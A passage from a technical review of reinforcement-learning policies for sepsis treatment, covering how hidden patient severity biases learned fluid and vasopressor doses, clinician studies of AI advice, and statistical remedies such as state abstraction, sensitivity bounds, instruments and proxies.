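| Pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Pressure of 55 or less and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained and high pressure in the central veins | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% of 9,409 |

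The AI Clinician chose the hazardous action less often than doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, withholding fluid from patients with low pressure in both arteries and veins, the difference was not statistically significant. The AI Clinician left dangerously low blood pressure untreated less often than doctors did, which is evidence against a strong general bias toward no treatment.

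The doctors' record is a weak standard, though, since they left more than half of these patients untreated. They did so more often when SOFA scores and lactate were low, perhaps because they accepted low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite the exclusions. The AI Clinician could have improved on the doctors' total by treating more of the milder patients while failing to treat some of the sickest. Counting the breaches separately at each level of lactate would show whether this happened.

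The rules also don't flag doses that are too low but not close to zero. A policy that gave the smallest vasopressor dose to every patient with a pressure below 55 would never break the first rule, even if some of them needed ten times as much. When Festor's team retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous action, the number of these actions fell from 20,079 to 18,929, and the new policy recommended more low-dose vasopressor. That may have helped some patients, but it is also the easiest way to satisfy the rule. Once designers have trained a policy on a set of rules, they need different tests to find out whether its doses are adequate.

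A rule can also cover changes in dose. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for jumps in either direction between no vasopressor and the highest dose level from one time window to the next. A learned policy recommended such a jump for 35% of 2,160 test patients, while their doctors made one for 2.6%. The policy recommended vasopressors in 38% of windows and doctors gave them in 15%, so the policy's overall use of the drug would not have suggested that it might suddenly withdraw treatment. The paper doesn't report how many jumps were downward.

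### Would a doctor at the bedside notice?

Doctors can examine the patient, so they may catch errors that no test of the records can find. Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with data from 18,143 MIMIC-IV patients and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician made decisions about four real cases on a screen, one without the AI's advice and three with it. The researchers had picked moments when the advice differed from what doctors usually did.

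Clinicians who saw the AI's advice made the same choice as the AI for both fluids and vasopressors 42% of the time, compared with 33% for those who hadn't seen it. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three either followed it completely or overruled it, depending on the case. Twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting the fluid advice but rejecting the vasopressor advice, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether the patient improved. These twelve were more willing to accept unexpected advice for stable patients than for those who were getting worse, which offers some protection where under-treatment is most dangerous.

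Clinicians noticed some very low doses. One said that giving a patient 75 mL of fluid over four hours was "like sprinkling water on her". Eleven mentioned bedside checks that the AI couldn't use, such as ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to send blood back to the heart and see whether more fluid might help.

A dose that is somewhat too low is harder to notice. One doctor who agreed with the AI about the general plan was glad to let it decide how much fluid to give. The study can't show how often such trust would lead to under-treatment, because clinicians recorded only whether they would start or increase a treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. If the AI recommended a small increase when the patient needed a large one, a clinician who chose "increase" would count as agreeing with it.

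*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 doctors in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and set exact doses before and after seeing advice. The researchers wrote the advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six patients. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones.

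These figures probably overstate how well doctors would catch the bias from pooling. Unsafe advice in the experiment meant extreme under- or overdosing, which the researchers warn may have inflated the stopping rate. They didn't report the rate for low doses separately. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which describes the same experiment, says doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, so most of the cases were clear-cut.

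Hospitals also couldn't measure the bias just by counting how often doctors overrule the system. If one recommendation in 20 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, only about 13% of the recommendations they overruled would be unsafe.

The doctors in the simulation chose widely different doses before they saw any advice, even though they had identical information. Suppose a policy recommends 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine for patients who would do best on 0.20. For any one patient, that dose could look like a colleague's reasonable choice. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the shortfall by comparing the doses for many similarly ill patients.

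## How can patient states be built so that severity is not lost?

An analyst who finds a state that mixes sicker and healthier patients can split it and relearn the policy. Designers can also try to prevent the mixing by choosing more carefully what goes into the states.

### When can two patients share a state?

The strictest answer comes from the theory of *state abstraction*, which deals with merging many detailed situations into fewer states. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought the various rules for merging into one framework. The rule that bears most directly on pooling is the strict condition of equal rewards and equal transition chances that Suau and colleagues describe. The survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) calls it *model-irrelevance*. For patients $s_1$ and $s_2$ to share a state,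 it requires that for every dose $a$ and every merged state $\bar s'$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{s'\in\bar s'}T(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in\bar s'}T(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

The sums run over the detailed conditions $s'$ that belong to $\bar s'$.

Splitting one state can make another break the rule, because the rule refers to the other merged states. Suppose two patients in state 40 each have a 25% chance of moving to state 312, and a designer splits state 312 into a mild half and a severe half. If one patient would go to the mild half and the other to the severe half, they no longer belong together in state 40. The designer then has to split state 40 too, and possibly the states that lead to it.

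Few real patients would meet the rule exactly. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, relax it by letting the rewards and probabilities differ by up to a small amount $\eta$. Like Hutter's, their limit on how much a policy learned from such states can lose is too loose to help in intensive care. With 750 states and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit guarantees nothing unless the probabilities agree to within about seven in a million.

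A calculation for a single decision is simpler and more helpful. If mortality on a dose varies by at most $\eta$ within a state, confounding by severity can shift the recorded mortality for that dose by at most $\eta$, and the difference between two doses by at most $2\eta$. To be sure of recognising a dose that lowers mortality by 4 points, a designer would need states in which mortality on each dose varies by less than 2 points. In the worked example of 800 mild and 200 severe patients, mortality on the low dose varies by 55 points.

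Model-irrelevance concerns patients' prospects, whatever the doctors did, while the causal requirement also depends on how doctors chose the doses. Lu, Shahn and colleagues call this requirement *sequential exchangeability* in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* The state must contain enough of what influenced both the dose and the outcome that, among patients in the same state, the doctor's choice of dose reveals nothing more about how ill they were.

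A state can meet the causal requirement but fail the stricter one. For example, if a genetic trait unknown to doctors changes how well a drug works, the comparison of doses is still right for the group of patients in the state, but one dose may not suit all of them. Lu and colleagues therefore want the state to include such *effect modifiers*. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, and advise asking clinicians whether the state leaves out anything important.

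### What can a state leave out?

Every extra variable spreads the records more thinly, so designers also need to know what they can drop. They can drop measurements that affected neither the dose nor the outcome. They can usually drop signs of a doctor's habits too, because these predict the dose but not the patient's prospects. (Canonical correlation analysis tends to keep them, which reduces overlap.)

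*Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for merging states in off-policy evaluation. The policy under evaluation must treat all patients in a merged state alike. The merged states must also have the Markov property, so that earlier states and doses add nothing to the prediction of what comes next. The paper shows that merging states this way can make the evaluation more accurate.

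Neither condition depends on how doctors chose the doses, so a confounded state can satisfy both. The worked example does, because it has only one decision and therefore no earlier history, and because a policy of giving everyone the low dose treats all 1,000 patients alike. Yet the estimated mortality under that policy is 6.5%, while the true figure is 16%. Designers using hospital records therefore need to check separately that nothing they leave out of the state influenced both the dose and the outcome.

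*Abstract Reward Processes* (Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) shows that states can omit severity if the importance weights account for it. The method first calculates each patient's weight from the full record. It then sorts the patients into coarse states and builds a table of weighted transition counts. Each table describes one policy and doesn't compare doses within a state. With enough data, the estimate approaches the policy's true value however coarse the states are. In the worked example, the correct weights give the true mortality of 16% even though all patients share one state.

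In tests that included a simulator built from intensive care records, the best version of this method beat existing methods in all 12 cases, and the median version did so in seven. But the method needs a full record that contains everything the doctors used, and it only evaluates policies. A policy still needs states that distinguish mild from severe patients in order to choose different doses for them.

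### More clusters

The simplest change is to use more clusters, but k-means divides patients along every variable, including those that don't matter. Information theory shows that if 48 variables were independent and normally distributed, sorting patients into 100 states could remove at most 17% of the average variance within a state, and 750 states at most 24%. Real clusters can do better because many measurements rise and fall together. With five variables instead of 48, 200 states could remove up to 88%. Pérez-Roig and colleagues also found that the composition of the state matters more than its size.

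More clusters also leave fewer patients on each dose in each cluster. The experiments by Gottesman and colleagues used about 250,000 windows from 19,275 patients. With 25 doses, each combination of cluster and dose has an average of 100 windows if there are 100 clusters, 50 if there are 200, and 13 if there are 750.

In the same experiments, rerunning k-means changed most of the recommended doses, and agreement between runs fell from 26% with 100 clusters to 14% with 200. If every state met the model-irrelevance rule and the records were unlimited, different groupings would give equally good policies that disagreed only where two doses tied. The low agreement therefore means that the states mixed different kinds of patient, that there were too few records for each dose, or that many doses had almost the same value. The experiment can't separate these causes, so the drop in agreement doesn't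 show that 200 states describe patients less well than 100.

### Dividing patients by severity first

A designer can sort patients into severity bands and then cluster within each band, rather than relying on k-means to separate them by severity. How much this helps depends on how well the severity measure identifies the patients whom doctors recognised as severely ill.

Suppose a score in the worked example labels 80% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones as high-risk, and its mistakes are unrelated to the dose. The high-risk state then contains 160 severe patients and 80 mild ones. The table compares this score with a much more specific one and a perfect one.

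| Patients labelled high-risk | Recorded mortality in the high-risk state, low dose | Same, high dose | Dose recommended there | Deaths per 1,000 under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split (all patients in one state) | 6.5% | 29.2% | Low | 160 |
| 80% of severe, 10% of mild | 15.0% | 38.2% | Low | 160 |
| 80% of severe, 1% of mild | 42.9% | 39.8% | High | 128 |
| All severe, no mild | 60% | 40% | High | 120 |

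In the three rows with a split, the remaining patients get the low dose. (With the perfect score, all of them are mild, so either dose is equally good.)

Two thirds of the patients whom the first score labels high-risk are severely ill, but using the score would not save any lives. Doctors gave the low dose to only 16 of the 160 severe patients in the high-risk state but to 72 of the 80 mild ones, so most of the patients there who got the low dose were still mild cases. Splitting patients by the score reduces the error in the estimates, but not enough to change the recommendation. The apparent harm of the high dose, weighted by the size of the two states, falls from 22.7 points to 14.2.

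Using the more specific score prevents 32 of the 40 avoidable deaths. Even so, slightly more patients die under the policy than the 124 who die under the doctors. The policy's advice for high-risk patients is also based on a 3-point difference in mortality, with only about 23 patients on the low dose. In a real hospital, chance could easily reverse that advice.

The score can be less accurate when doctors are worse at singling out severe patients for the high dose. Suppose they give it to 30% of mild patients and 50% of severe ones. Without a split, recorded mortality is 13.3% on the low dose and 15.3% on the high dose, so the algorithm still wrongly recommends the low dose. With the first score, mortality in the high-risk state is 37.4% on the low dose and 31.9% on the high dose. The algorithm then recommends the high dose there, and deaths fall from 160 to 128.

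The score should use only measurements taken before the dose. The full SOFA score is a poor choice because it includes the vasopressor dose.

### Past doses and trends

Past doses can reveal severity that treatment has masked. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of leaving them out by training a Q-network on hourly data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients, using a second network to condense each patient's history into the state. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of the hours. When the state included the total of past doses, the learned policy recommended none in 40% of the hours, but without that total it always recommended some. Across two versions of the network, leaving out past doses multiplied the average vasopressor dose by 1.6 to 1.8 and the average fluid dose by 1.7 to 3.1.

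If the state leaves out past treatment, reinforcement learning can recommend too much treatment instead of too little. Lu and colleagues explain that heavy past treatment can harm patients and also make doctors less willing to give more. For example, a patient who has already received 8 litres of fluid may have fluid in the lungs, so the doctors hold back, and the patient does badly anyway. If the state doesn't include the 8 litres, holding back looks like the cause of the bad outcome.

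Leaving out past doses can therefore bias the policy in either direction. The bias towards more treatment may have been stronger in this experiment, but the policies trained without past doses varied a lot with the network's random starting values.

A running total can't show whether a patient's norepinephrine dose is climbing or doctors are weaning the patient off the drug, and a single lactate value can't show whether lactate is rising or falling, so the state must also include recent changes. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, keep the whole sequence by representing each stay as a network of linked 4-hour windows, with the dose attached to the link between one window and the next. Their results were promising, but they stress that good patient states are hard to learn in sepsis.

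### Clusters guided by outcomes

Ordinary clustering may group patients by age or body mass index, whether or not these matter in sepsis. Hilders, Lijović and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping*, used outcomes to guide the grouping. They trained a neural network on intensive care records from Amsterdam to condense each patient's course so far into a short list of numbers. Small add-on networks used this list to predict 90-day mortality, the remaining length of stay, and whether the patient would need ventilation or kidney replacement therapy in the next time window. The add-on networks were too simple to find complex patterns, so the list had to contain the information needed for these predictions.

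K-means then sorted the lists into six groups, whose 90-day mortality ranged from 8.8% to 80.4%. The groups separate the extremes well but are still broad. The largest contained a third of the windows and had a mortality of 57.3%. When Hilders and colleagues used the groups as states to estimate the value of doctors' treatments, the combination of fluid and vasopressor that looked best varied by group. In states this broad, confounding by severity alone could produce such differences.

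Similar predicted outcomes also don't justify putting two patients in the same state. Suppose one kind of patient has 30% mortality on any dose. Another kind has 60% mortality on the low dose and 30% on the high dose, and doctors always give these patients the high dose. A model trained on the records would predict 30% for both kinds and might group them together. Because only the first kind ever received the low dose, the low dose would look as good as the high dose for the whole group. A policy that gave everyone the low dose would double the mortality of the second kind. Model-irrelevance prevents this because it requires patients in the same state to have equal prospects on every dose, including those that doctors avoided.

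Hilders and colleagues left fluids and vasopressors out of the clustering so that treatment would not define the groups. This avoids the circularity of using the septic shock label, which depends partly on vasopressor use, but it discards the past doses that could reveal severe illness masked by treatment.

### Shorter time windows

A 4-hour window pools different moments in the same patient's illness, so it can hide a brief drop in blood pressure. Hourly readings of 50, 60, 72 and 78 mm Hg, for example, average 65, the usual target.

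Measurements taken after a dose cause a related problem because they already reflect its effect. Lu and colleagues moved any measurement that followed a dose into the next window. Sun and Tang instead matched each window's measurements with the dose given in the following window. Sun and Tang's pairing ensures that the measurements come before the dose, but with long windows they can be several hours old by the time the dose is given.

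Sun and Tang compared windows of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in 18,377 MIMIC-III stays. They found a small advantage for the two shortest windows, but it depended on how they modelled the doctors' choices. On hourly test data, estimated survival was 95.8% for the policy with 1-hour windows, 97.6% for 4-hour windows and 93.3% for 8-hour windows, compared with 94.1% for the doctors. The confidence intervals of the three policies overlap. Almost all the policies most often recommended no vasopressor and little fluid, whatever the window. That may be right for most patients in the data, but the results don't show what the policies recommended for the sickest ones.

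Shorter windows also make a policy harder to evaluate, because each stay contains more decisions where the policy can differ from the doctors. In the same study, effective sample sizes reached more than 350 patients on 8-hour validation data but only about 80 on hourly data.

Longer windows may also make the policy recommend higher vasopressor doses. In one version of the network that Lu and colleagues tested, the policy chose one of the two highest vasopressor levels in 26% of 1-hour windows and 55% of 4-hour windows, while doctors did so in 7% and 13%. Some increase is automatic because a longer window is more likely to include treatment, but the policy's share rose by 29 percentage points, compared with 6 for the doctors.

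### Learned states with a severity term

Continuous states don't force patients with different measurements into the same group, but a neural network can still place them very close together. Designers often train the network to reconstruct a patient's measurements or predict the next ones. If all measurements count equally, this training penalizes an error in lactate no more than an equal error in sodium, much as in k-means. The Q-network then blurs severity further, because it usually gives similar values to patients whose states are close together. If few severe patients received the low dose, its estimate of how well that dose works for them depends heavily on healthier patients with similar states who did receive it.

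Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rewards the network for keeping severity in the state. The network learns by minimizing

$$L=L_{\text{pred}}-\lambda\,(\rho_{\text{SOFA}}+\rho_{\text{SAPS-II}}+\rho_{\text{OASIS}}),$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in predicting the patient's measurements. Each $\rho$ is the correlation between the learned state and one of three standard severity scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the correlations count.

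The resulting policy had an estimated value of 0.92 with the severity term and 0.64 without it, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. If we ignore discounting, these values correspond to survival rates of 96% and 82%, compared with 90.8% among the real patients. The improvement disappeared when training went on too long, and the estimated value fell to almost zero. Gao thinks such instability explains why an earlier study found no benefit from adding severity scores.

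These results don't show that the severity term prevents under-treatment. The values come from weighted importance sampling, which can give a policy a higher value for disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients. Gao also used those values to choose the best settings, which biases the reported values upward, and didn't check the recommended doses. One of the three severity scores is SOFA, which is calculated partly from vasopressor dose, so the severity term partly trains the state to encode how much vasopressor the patient was getting.

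A continuous state that includes past doses can still lead to doses that fit severity badly, as the policies of Lu and colleagues show. In patients with SOFA scores below 5, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. In high-risk patients, doctors commonly gave the maximum doses of both treatments, but the policies rarely did. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may not have adjusted properly for severity, and mention that the network may have extrapolated to doses that doctors rarely gave. The SOFA score also exaggerates the contrast because it depends on the vasopressor dose.

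Other design choices also changed the doses. The researchers condensed patients' histories with two standard kinds of network and had no medical or statistical reason to prefer either. The policy gave no vasopressor in 40% of hours with one network and 23% with the other. Changing only the random starting values produced policies with similar estimated values but noticeably different vasopressor doses, so the researchers could not use the estimates to choose between them.

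Lu and colleagues propose looking for recommendations that stay the same across many reasonable designs. Experts could then review these recommendations, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. This would remove advice that depends on an arbitrary choice of network or window, but not a bias that all the designs share, such as one that would arise if doctors had relied on a sign of severity that nobody recorded.

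## What can be done when severity was never recorded?

A better state representation can't recover severity that nobody recorded. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* notes that what doctors learn by looking at patients and talking to them is rarely entered in the electronic record. Park and colleagues tried to predict doctors' doses up to six hours ahead from 95 recorded variables, but the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. The unexplained variation may be partly due to weak models or doctors' habits, but some of it probably comes from unrecorded signs of severity. The remaining options require either new data or an assumption that can't be confirmed from the records.

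### How strong would hidden severity have to be?

The E-value, which Kalimouttou's team calculated for the vasopressin rule, is a simple form of *sensitivity analysis*, a calculation of how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive it from two ratios. $RR_{EU}$ measures how much more common the hidden factor is in one dose group than in the other. $RR_{UD}$ is the largest amount by which the factor multiplies the risk of death among patients on the same dose. Together they can distort the recorded death ratio by at most

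$$B=\frac{RR_{EU}\times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU}+RR_{UD}-1}.$$

In the worked example of 800 mild and 200 severe patients, recorded mortality is 29.2% on the high dose and 6.5% on the low dose, a ratio of 4.5. The E-value is $4.5+\sqrt{4.5\times3.5}\approx8.5$. A hidden factor could explain all of the apparent harm if it were 8.5 times as common in the high-dose group and multiplied the risk of death by 8.5. The lower end of the confidence interval is a ratio of 3.2, which gives an E-value of 5.9.

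*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) discusses a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The E-value was 7.2, and VanderWeele and Ding judged that only relatively strong confounding could explain the result away. By that standard, an E-value of 8.5 looks reassuring, and an analyst might conclude that the high dose causes deaths.

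But severity is an even stronger confounder in the worked example. Severe patients make up 69% of the high-dose group and 2.7% of the low-dose group, a ratio of about 26. On the low dose, they die 12 times as often as mild patients. These ratios give $B\approx8.4$, so the true death ratio could be as low as 4.5/8.4, or 0.54. The true ratio is 0.75, which favours the high dose.

Ratios that would be unusually large for smoking and breastfeeding may be common in intensive care, where doctors choose doses according to the patient's danger of dying. Analysts can roughly judge what is plausible by calculating both ratios for a recorded sign of severity, such as lactate. An E-value also depends on which variables the analyst has adjusted for, because the hidden factor must have this strength beyond theirs. VanderWeele and Ding add that a factor that strong could explain the result but wouldn't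 necessarily do so. A rare factor, for instance, causes less bias.

### Bounds on a policy's value

Researchers can also calculate the range of outcomes that a policy might have. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, limit how strongly the hidden factor $u$ can influence doctors. They assume that it multiplies or divides the odds of receiving a dose by at most $\Gamma$, compared with the odds for the whole state:

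$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))}\le\Gamma.$$

If $\Gamma=1$, the hidden factor has no influence on the dose. In the worked example, the odds of getting the high dose are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 0.35 to 1 for the whole state, so the true $\Gamma$ is about 26. With a single decision, each value of $\Gamma$ gives these ranges of possible mortality:

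| Γ | Everyone on the low dose | Everyone on the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 5.6–8.2% | 18.4–50.9% |
| 4.5 | 5.2–12.4% | 12.4–70.0% |
| 26 | 4.9–29.9% | 8.4–79.6% |

The low dose looks better until $\Gamma$ reaches about 4.5, where the ranges meet. At the true value of 26, the ranges include the true figures of 16% and 12%, but they overlap too much to show which dose is better. They start to overlap at 4.5 rather than 8.5 because this method limits only the factor's influence on doctors and allows it to predict death perfectly.

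An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018), uses this kind of limit to choose treatment rules as well as evaluate them. The choice depends on what the designer wants to guarantee. In every row of the table, a designer who minimises the worst possible mortality would wrongly pick the low dose. A more cautious designer would change the doctors' practice only if the new policy were certain to bring mortality below their 12.4%. Once $\Gamma$ exceeds 4.5, neither dose meets that condition, so the doctors' practice stays in place.

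### Why the bounds widen with each decision

In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation*, Namkoong and colleagues use a toy example to show how confounding builds up. In a version adapted to sepsis, half the patients are severely ill and will die on any dose, and the other half will live on any dose. At each decision, doctors give the high dose to 59% of the severe patients and 41% of the mild ones. This is mild selection, with $\Gamma=2$ in the version of the measure that Namkoong's team uses. (Their version compares the odds for the two kinds of patient directly. By that measure, the earlier worked example has a $\Gamma$ of 81.)

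After one decision, 59% of the patients on the high dose are severely ill. After $T$ decisions, severe patients outnumber mild ones by $\Gamma^{T/2}$ to 1 among those who got the high dose every time. With 14 decisions, about as many as in a typical AI Clinician record, the ratio is 128 to 1. Standard evaluation would estimate 99% mortality for always giving the high dose and 1% for always giving the low dose, although the true mortality is 50% for both.

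Bounds have to allow for this accumulation. A patient's importance weight is the product of one ratio per decision, so if each ratio could be wrong by a factor of 2, the weight could be wrong by a factor of more than 16,000 after 14 decisions. Kallus and Zhou warn that bounds built this way may be too conservative to be useful. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such bounds become uninformative at any realistic $\Gamma$ after more than a handful of decisions.

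Confounding that acts on many decisions creates uncertainty that a better calculation doesn't remove. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) reports lower bounds for $\Gamma$ values of 1.5, 2 and 10 over increasingly long series of decisions. The gap between these bounds and the value without confounding grew as the series got longer. The bounds provably become tight over long series, so the growing gap reflects uncertainty from the confounding itself.

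Researchers can narrow the bounds by assuming more about the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou assume that earlier treatment doesn't influence it. That assumption could suit an undiagnosed chronic illness but not the severity of shock. They also study the long-run average of a process that never ends, whereas a patient with sepsis dies or leaves hospital. They tested their method on small artificial problems, including a three-by-three grid.

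Namkoong's team instead assumes that the hidden factor affects only one known decision. In their example, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and so affect the first decision about antibiotics, but they assume that staff then follow protocols based on recorded signs. In simulated sepsis data with up to five decisions per patient and a true $\Gamma$ of 5, their method supported the conclusion that immediate antibiotics were better up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6, while a cruder bound supported it only up to 1.75.

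That result is encouraging for a single decision about antibiotics, but doctors adjusting norepinephrine can see the patient's skin and breathing every time they change the dose. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would require a different mathematical approach.

### Instruments and proxies

Researchers can sometimes use extra variables to recover the effect of a dose even when nobody recorded severity. One such variable is doctors' habits. Suppose a hospital has two teams, and the day of admission determines which team treats a patient. Each team sees 800 mild and 200 severe patients. Team A chooses doses as in the worked example. Team B also gives the high dose to 10% of its mild patients, but to only half of its severe ones.

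| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on the high dose | 260 | 180 |
| Mortality on the low dose | 6.5% | 11.7% |
| Mortality on the high dose | 29.2% | 24.4% |
| Mortality of all patients | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Team A gave the high dose to 80 more patients and had 16 fewer deaths, so the dose prevented one death for every five extra patients treated. This is its true effect in severe patients, even though the dose looks harmful within each team.

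Statisticians call a variable like the team an *instrument*. It must change the dose, have no connection with how ill the patients are, and affect survival only through the dose. The last condition may fail if a team that starts norepinephrine early also drains infections sooner. The estimate applies only to the patients the teams treat differently, so it doesn't give the 4-point benefit for the whole state. It also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 patients per team, the confidence interval for the 1.6-point difference in mortality extends 3 points either way.

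A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects hidden severity imperfectly. The score described in the previous section labels 80% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones as high-risk, and splitting the state by this score saved no lives. An analyst who knew those error rates could do better. The score labels 88 of the 740 low-dose patients as high-risk. If $x$ of the 740 are severely ill, then

$$0.8x+0.1(740-x)=88,$$

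so $x=20$. The same calculation for the patients who died gives 12 deaths among those 20 patients, which is the true mortality of 60%.

If nobody recorded severity, the error rates are unknown, but a second proxy can make up for this. Call the proxies $Z$ and $W$, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The analyst looks for a *bridge function* $h$ that satisfies

$$E[Y\mid z,a]=\sum_w h(w,a)\,P(w\mid z,a)$$

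for every value $z$ of the first proxy. The estimated mortality with everyone on dose $a$ is then $\sum_w h(w,a)P(w)$. This works only if, among equally ill patients on the same dose, $Z$ has no further connection with death, and if $W$ depends on severity but not on the dose or on $Z$. Both must also vary enough with severity. The number of times nurses checked on a patient might serve as $Z$, unless the checks themselves saved lives.

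Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies with *negative controls*, variables that share the hidden cause but have no causal link with the treatment or the outcome. They draw on several datasets because one hospital may have a suitable instrument and another a suitable proxy. The analyst must also know which causal relationships are the same in all hospitals. They support the framework with mathematical guarantees and numerical experiments. For problems with many decisions, the guarantees assume that patients' conditions change according to a linear model with normally distributed noise.

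*Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) uses a step between the decision and its effect. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient may take less than prescribed. If severity influences the prescription but not how closely the patient follows it, and the prescription affects the patient only through the amount taken, an analyst can reweight the records to remove the confounding.

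Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, not on patients. It would be hard to apply to vasopressors because intensive care nurses adjust infusions while watching the patient, so severity probably affects the delivered dose too. The method would also fail if patients always received exactly what the doctor ordered, because it needs records in which the same order led to different doses.

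### What does the hidden-action study correct?

Hospital records can also be wrong about the treatment. A nurse may enter a dose late, or a patient may never receive a drug the doctor ordered. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) develops an estimator called LURE for such data.

LURE uses a patient's next measurements to help estimate which treatment the patient actually received. If the record shows no fluid but the next measurements look like those of patients who received it, LURE raises its estimate of the probability that this patient received fluid. It uses these probabilities to refit its models of treatments and outcomes, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until they stabilize.

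Bian and colleagues applied LURE to 500 MIMIC-III stays with complete data for 20 decision points. At each point, the only choice was whether to give intravenous fluid. They compared LURE with a standard doubly robust estimator that takes the recorded treatment as correct. Lower values are better, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Policy | Standard estimator | LURE |
|---|---|---|
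| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78–68.79) | 62.10 (60.16–64.04) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 (64.27–69.55) | 65.92 (64.30–67.53) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42–71.88) | 68.63 (67.03–70.22) |

Each value is a discounted sum of SOFA scores. Because the study's discount factor is 0.9, dividing the sum by 10 turns it into a weighted average score. On this scale, the standard estimator produces 6.6 for always giving fluid and 6.7 for never giving it, while LURE produces 6.2 and 6.9.

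This clearer difference doesn't show that LURE has removed confounding by severity. The method assumes that the state includes everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. It also assumes that the recorded treatment, the SOFA score and the next state are unrelated among patients with the same state and true treatment. Hidden severity breaks this assumption, because a sicker patient tends to have both a worse score and a worse next state. The algorithm could then attribute the effects of severity to a treatment that the patient never received.

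LURE's estimates stayed close to the true values in simulations where the treatment was recorded incorrectly for 5% to 30% of decisions, but those simulations had no hidden severity. The MIMIC-III analysis also required 20 complete decision points, which would exclude patients who died or left intensive care early.

### Staying close to what doctors do

Many offline algorithms guard against unfamiliar doses. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes two ways to do this. Behaviour constraints keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and *pessimism* lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or missing in the data. Wanjari's own method reduces the reward for a given patient and dose by a penalty that grows with their distance from the ten most similar records.

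These safeguards help against untried and rare doses but don't remove confounding, because the dose that looks too good may be the common one, as the low dose is in the worked example. A pessimistic algorithm might judge each dose by the upper end of the confidence interval for its mortality, which in that example is 8.3% for the low dose and 34.8% for the high dose. This would increase the low dose's apparent advantage from 22.7 to 26.5 percentage points.

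When the state doesn't include severity, a policy that gives the high dose as often as the doctors do still doesn't reproduce their results. If it gave the high dose to a random 26% of patients, the same share as the doctors, most of those patients would be mildly ill, and mortality would be 15.0%, compared with 12.4% under the doctors. A constraint that let the policy reduce the high-dose share by at most 10 percentage points would limit further harm. Mortality would rise to 15.4%, compared with 16% if everyone got the low dose.

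Liao's team adjusts for confounding first, then uses pessimism to allow for limited data. Wanjari's method has no step for confounding. In a test on MIMIC-III, its policy agreed with doctors 86.4% of the time in the last few windows of a stay, compared with 75.0% for the algorithm the method extends. Agreement with doctors is not evidence of better survival, and some of those last decisions may have been to withdraw treatment from dying patients.

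Intermediate rewards are another partial remedy. A reward for falling lactate gives the algorithm feedback within hours and, because it measures change, cancels any fixed difference in lactate between patients. But doctors often raise the dose because a patient is getting worse. If lactate would have kept rising anyway, the algorithm will wrongly attribute the rise to the dose. The designer has to assume that, without the extra treatment, patients in the same state would have changed in the same way, and that a better lactate level means better survival. Intermediate rewards can also reduce or increase the recommended treatment. They lowered the average fluid dose in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, but probably encouraged the early use of vasopressin in the rule Kalimouttou's team learned.

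### Testing a policy on new patients

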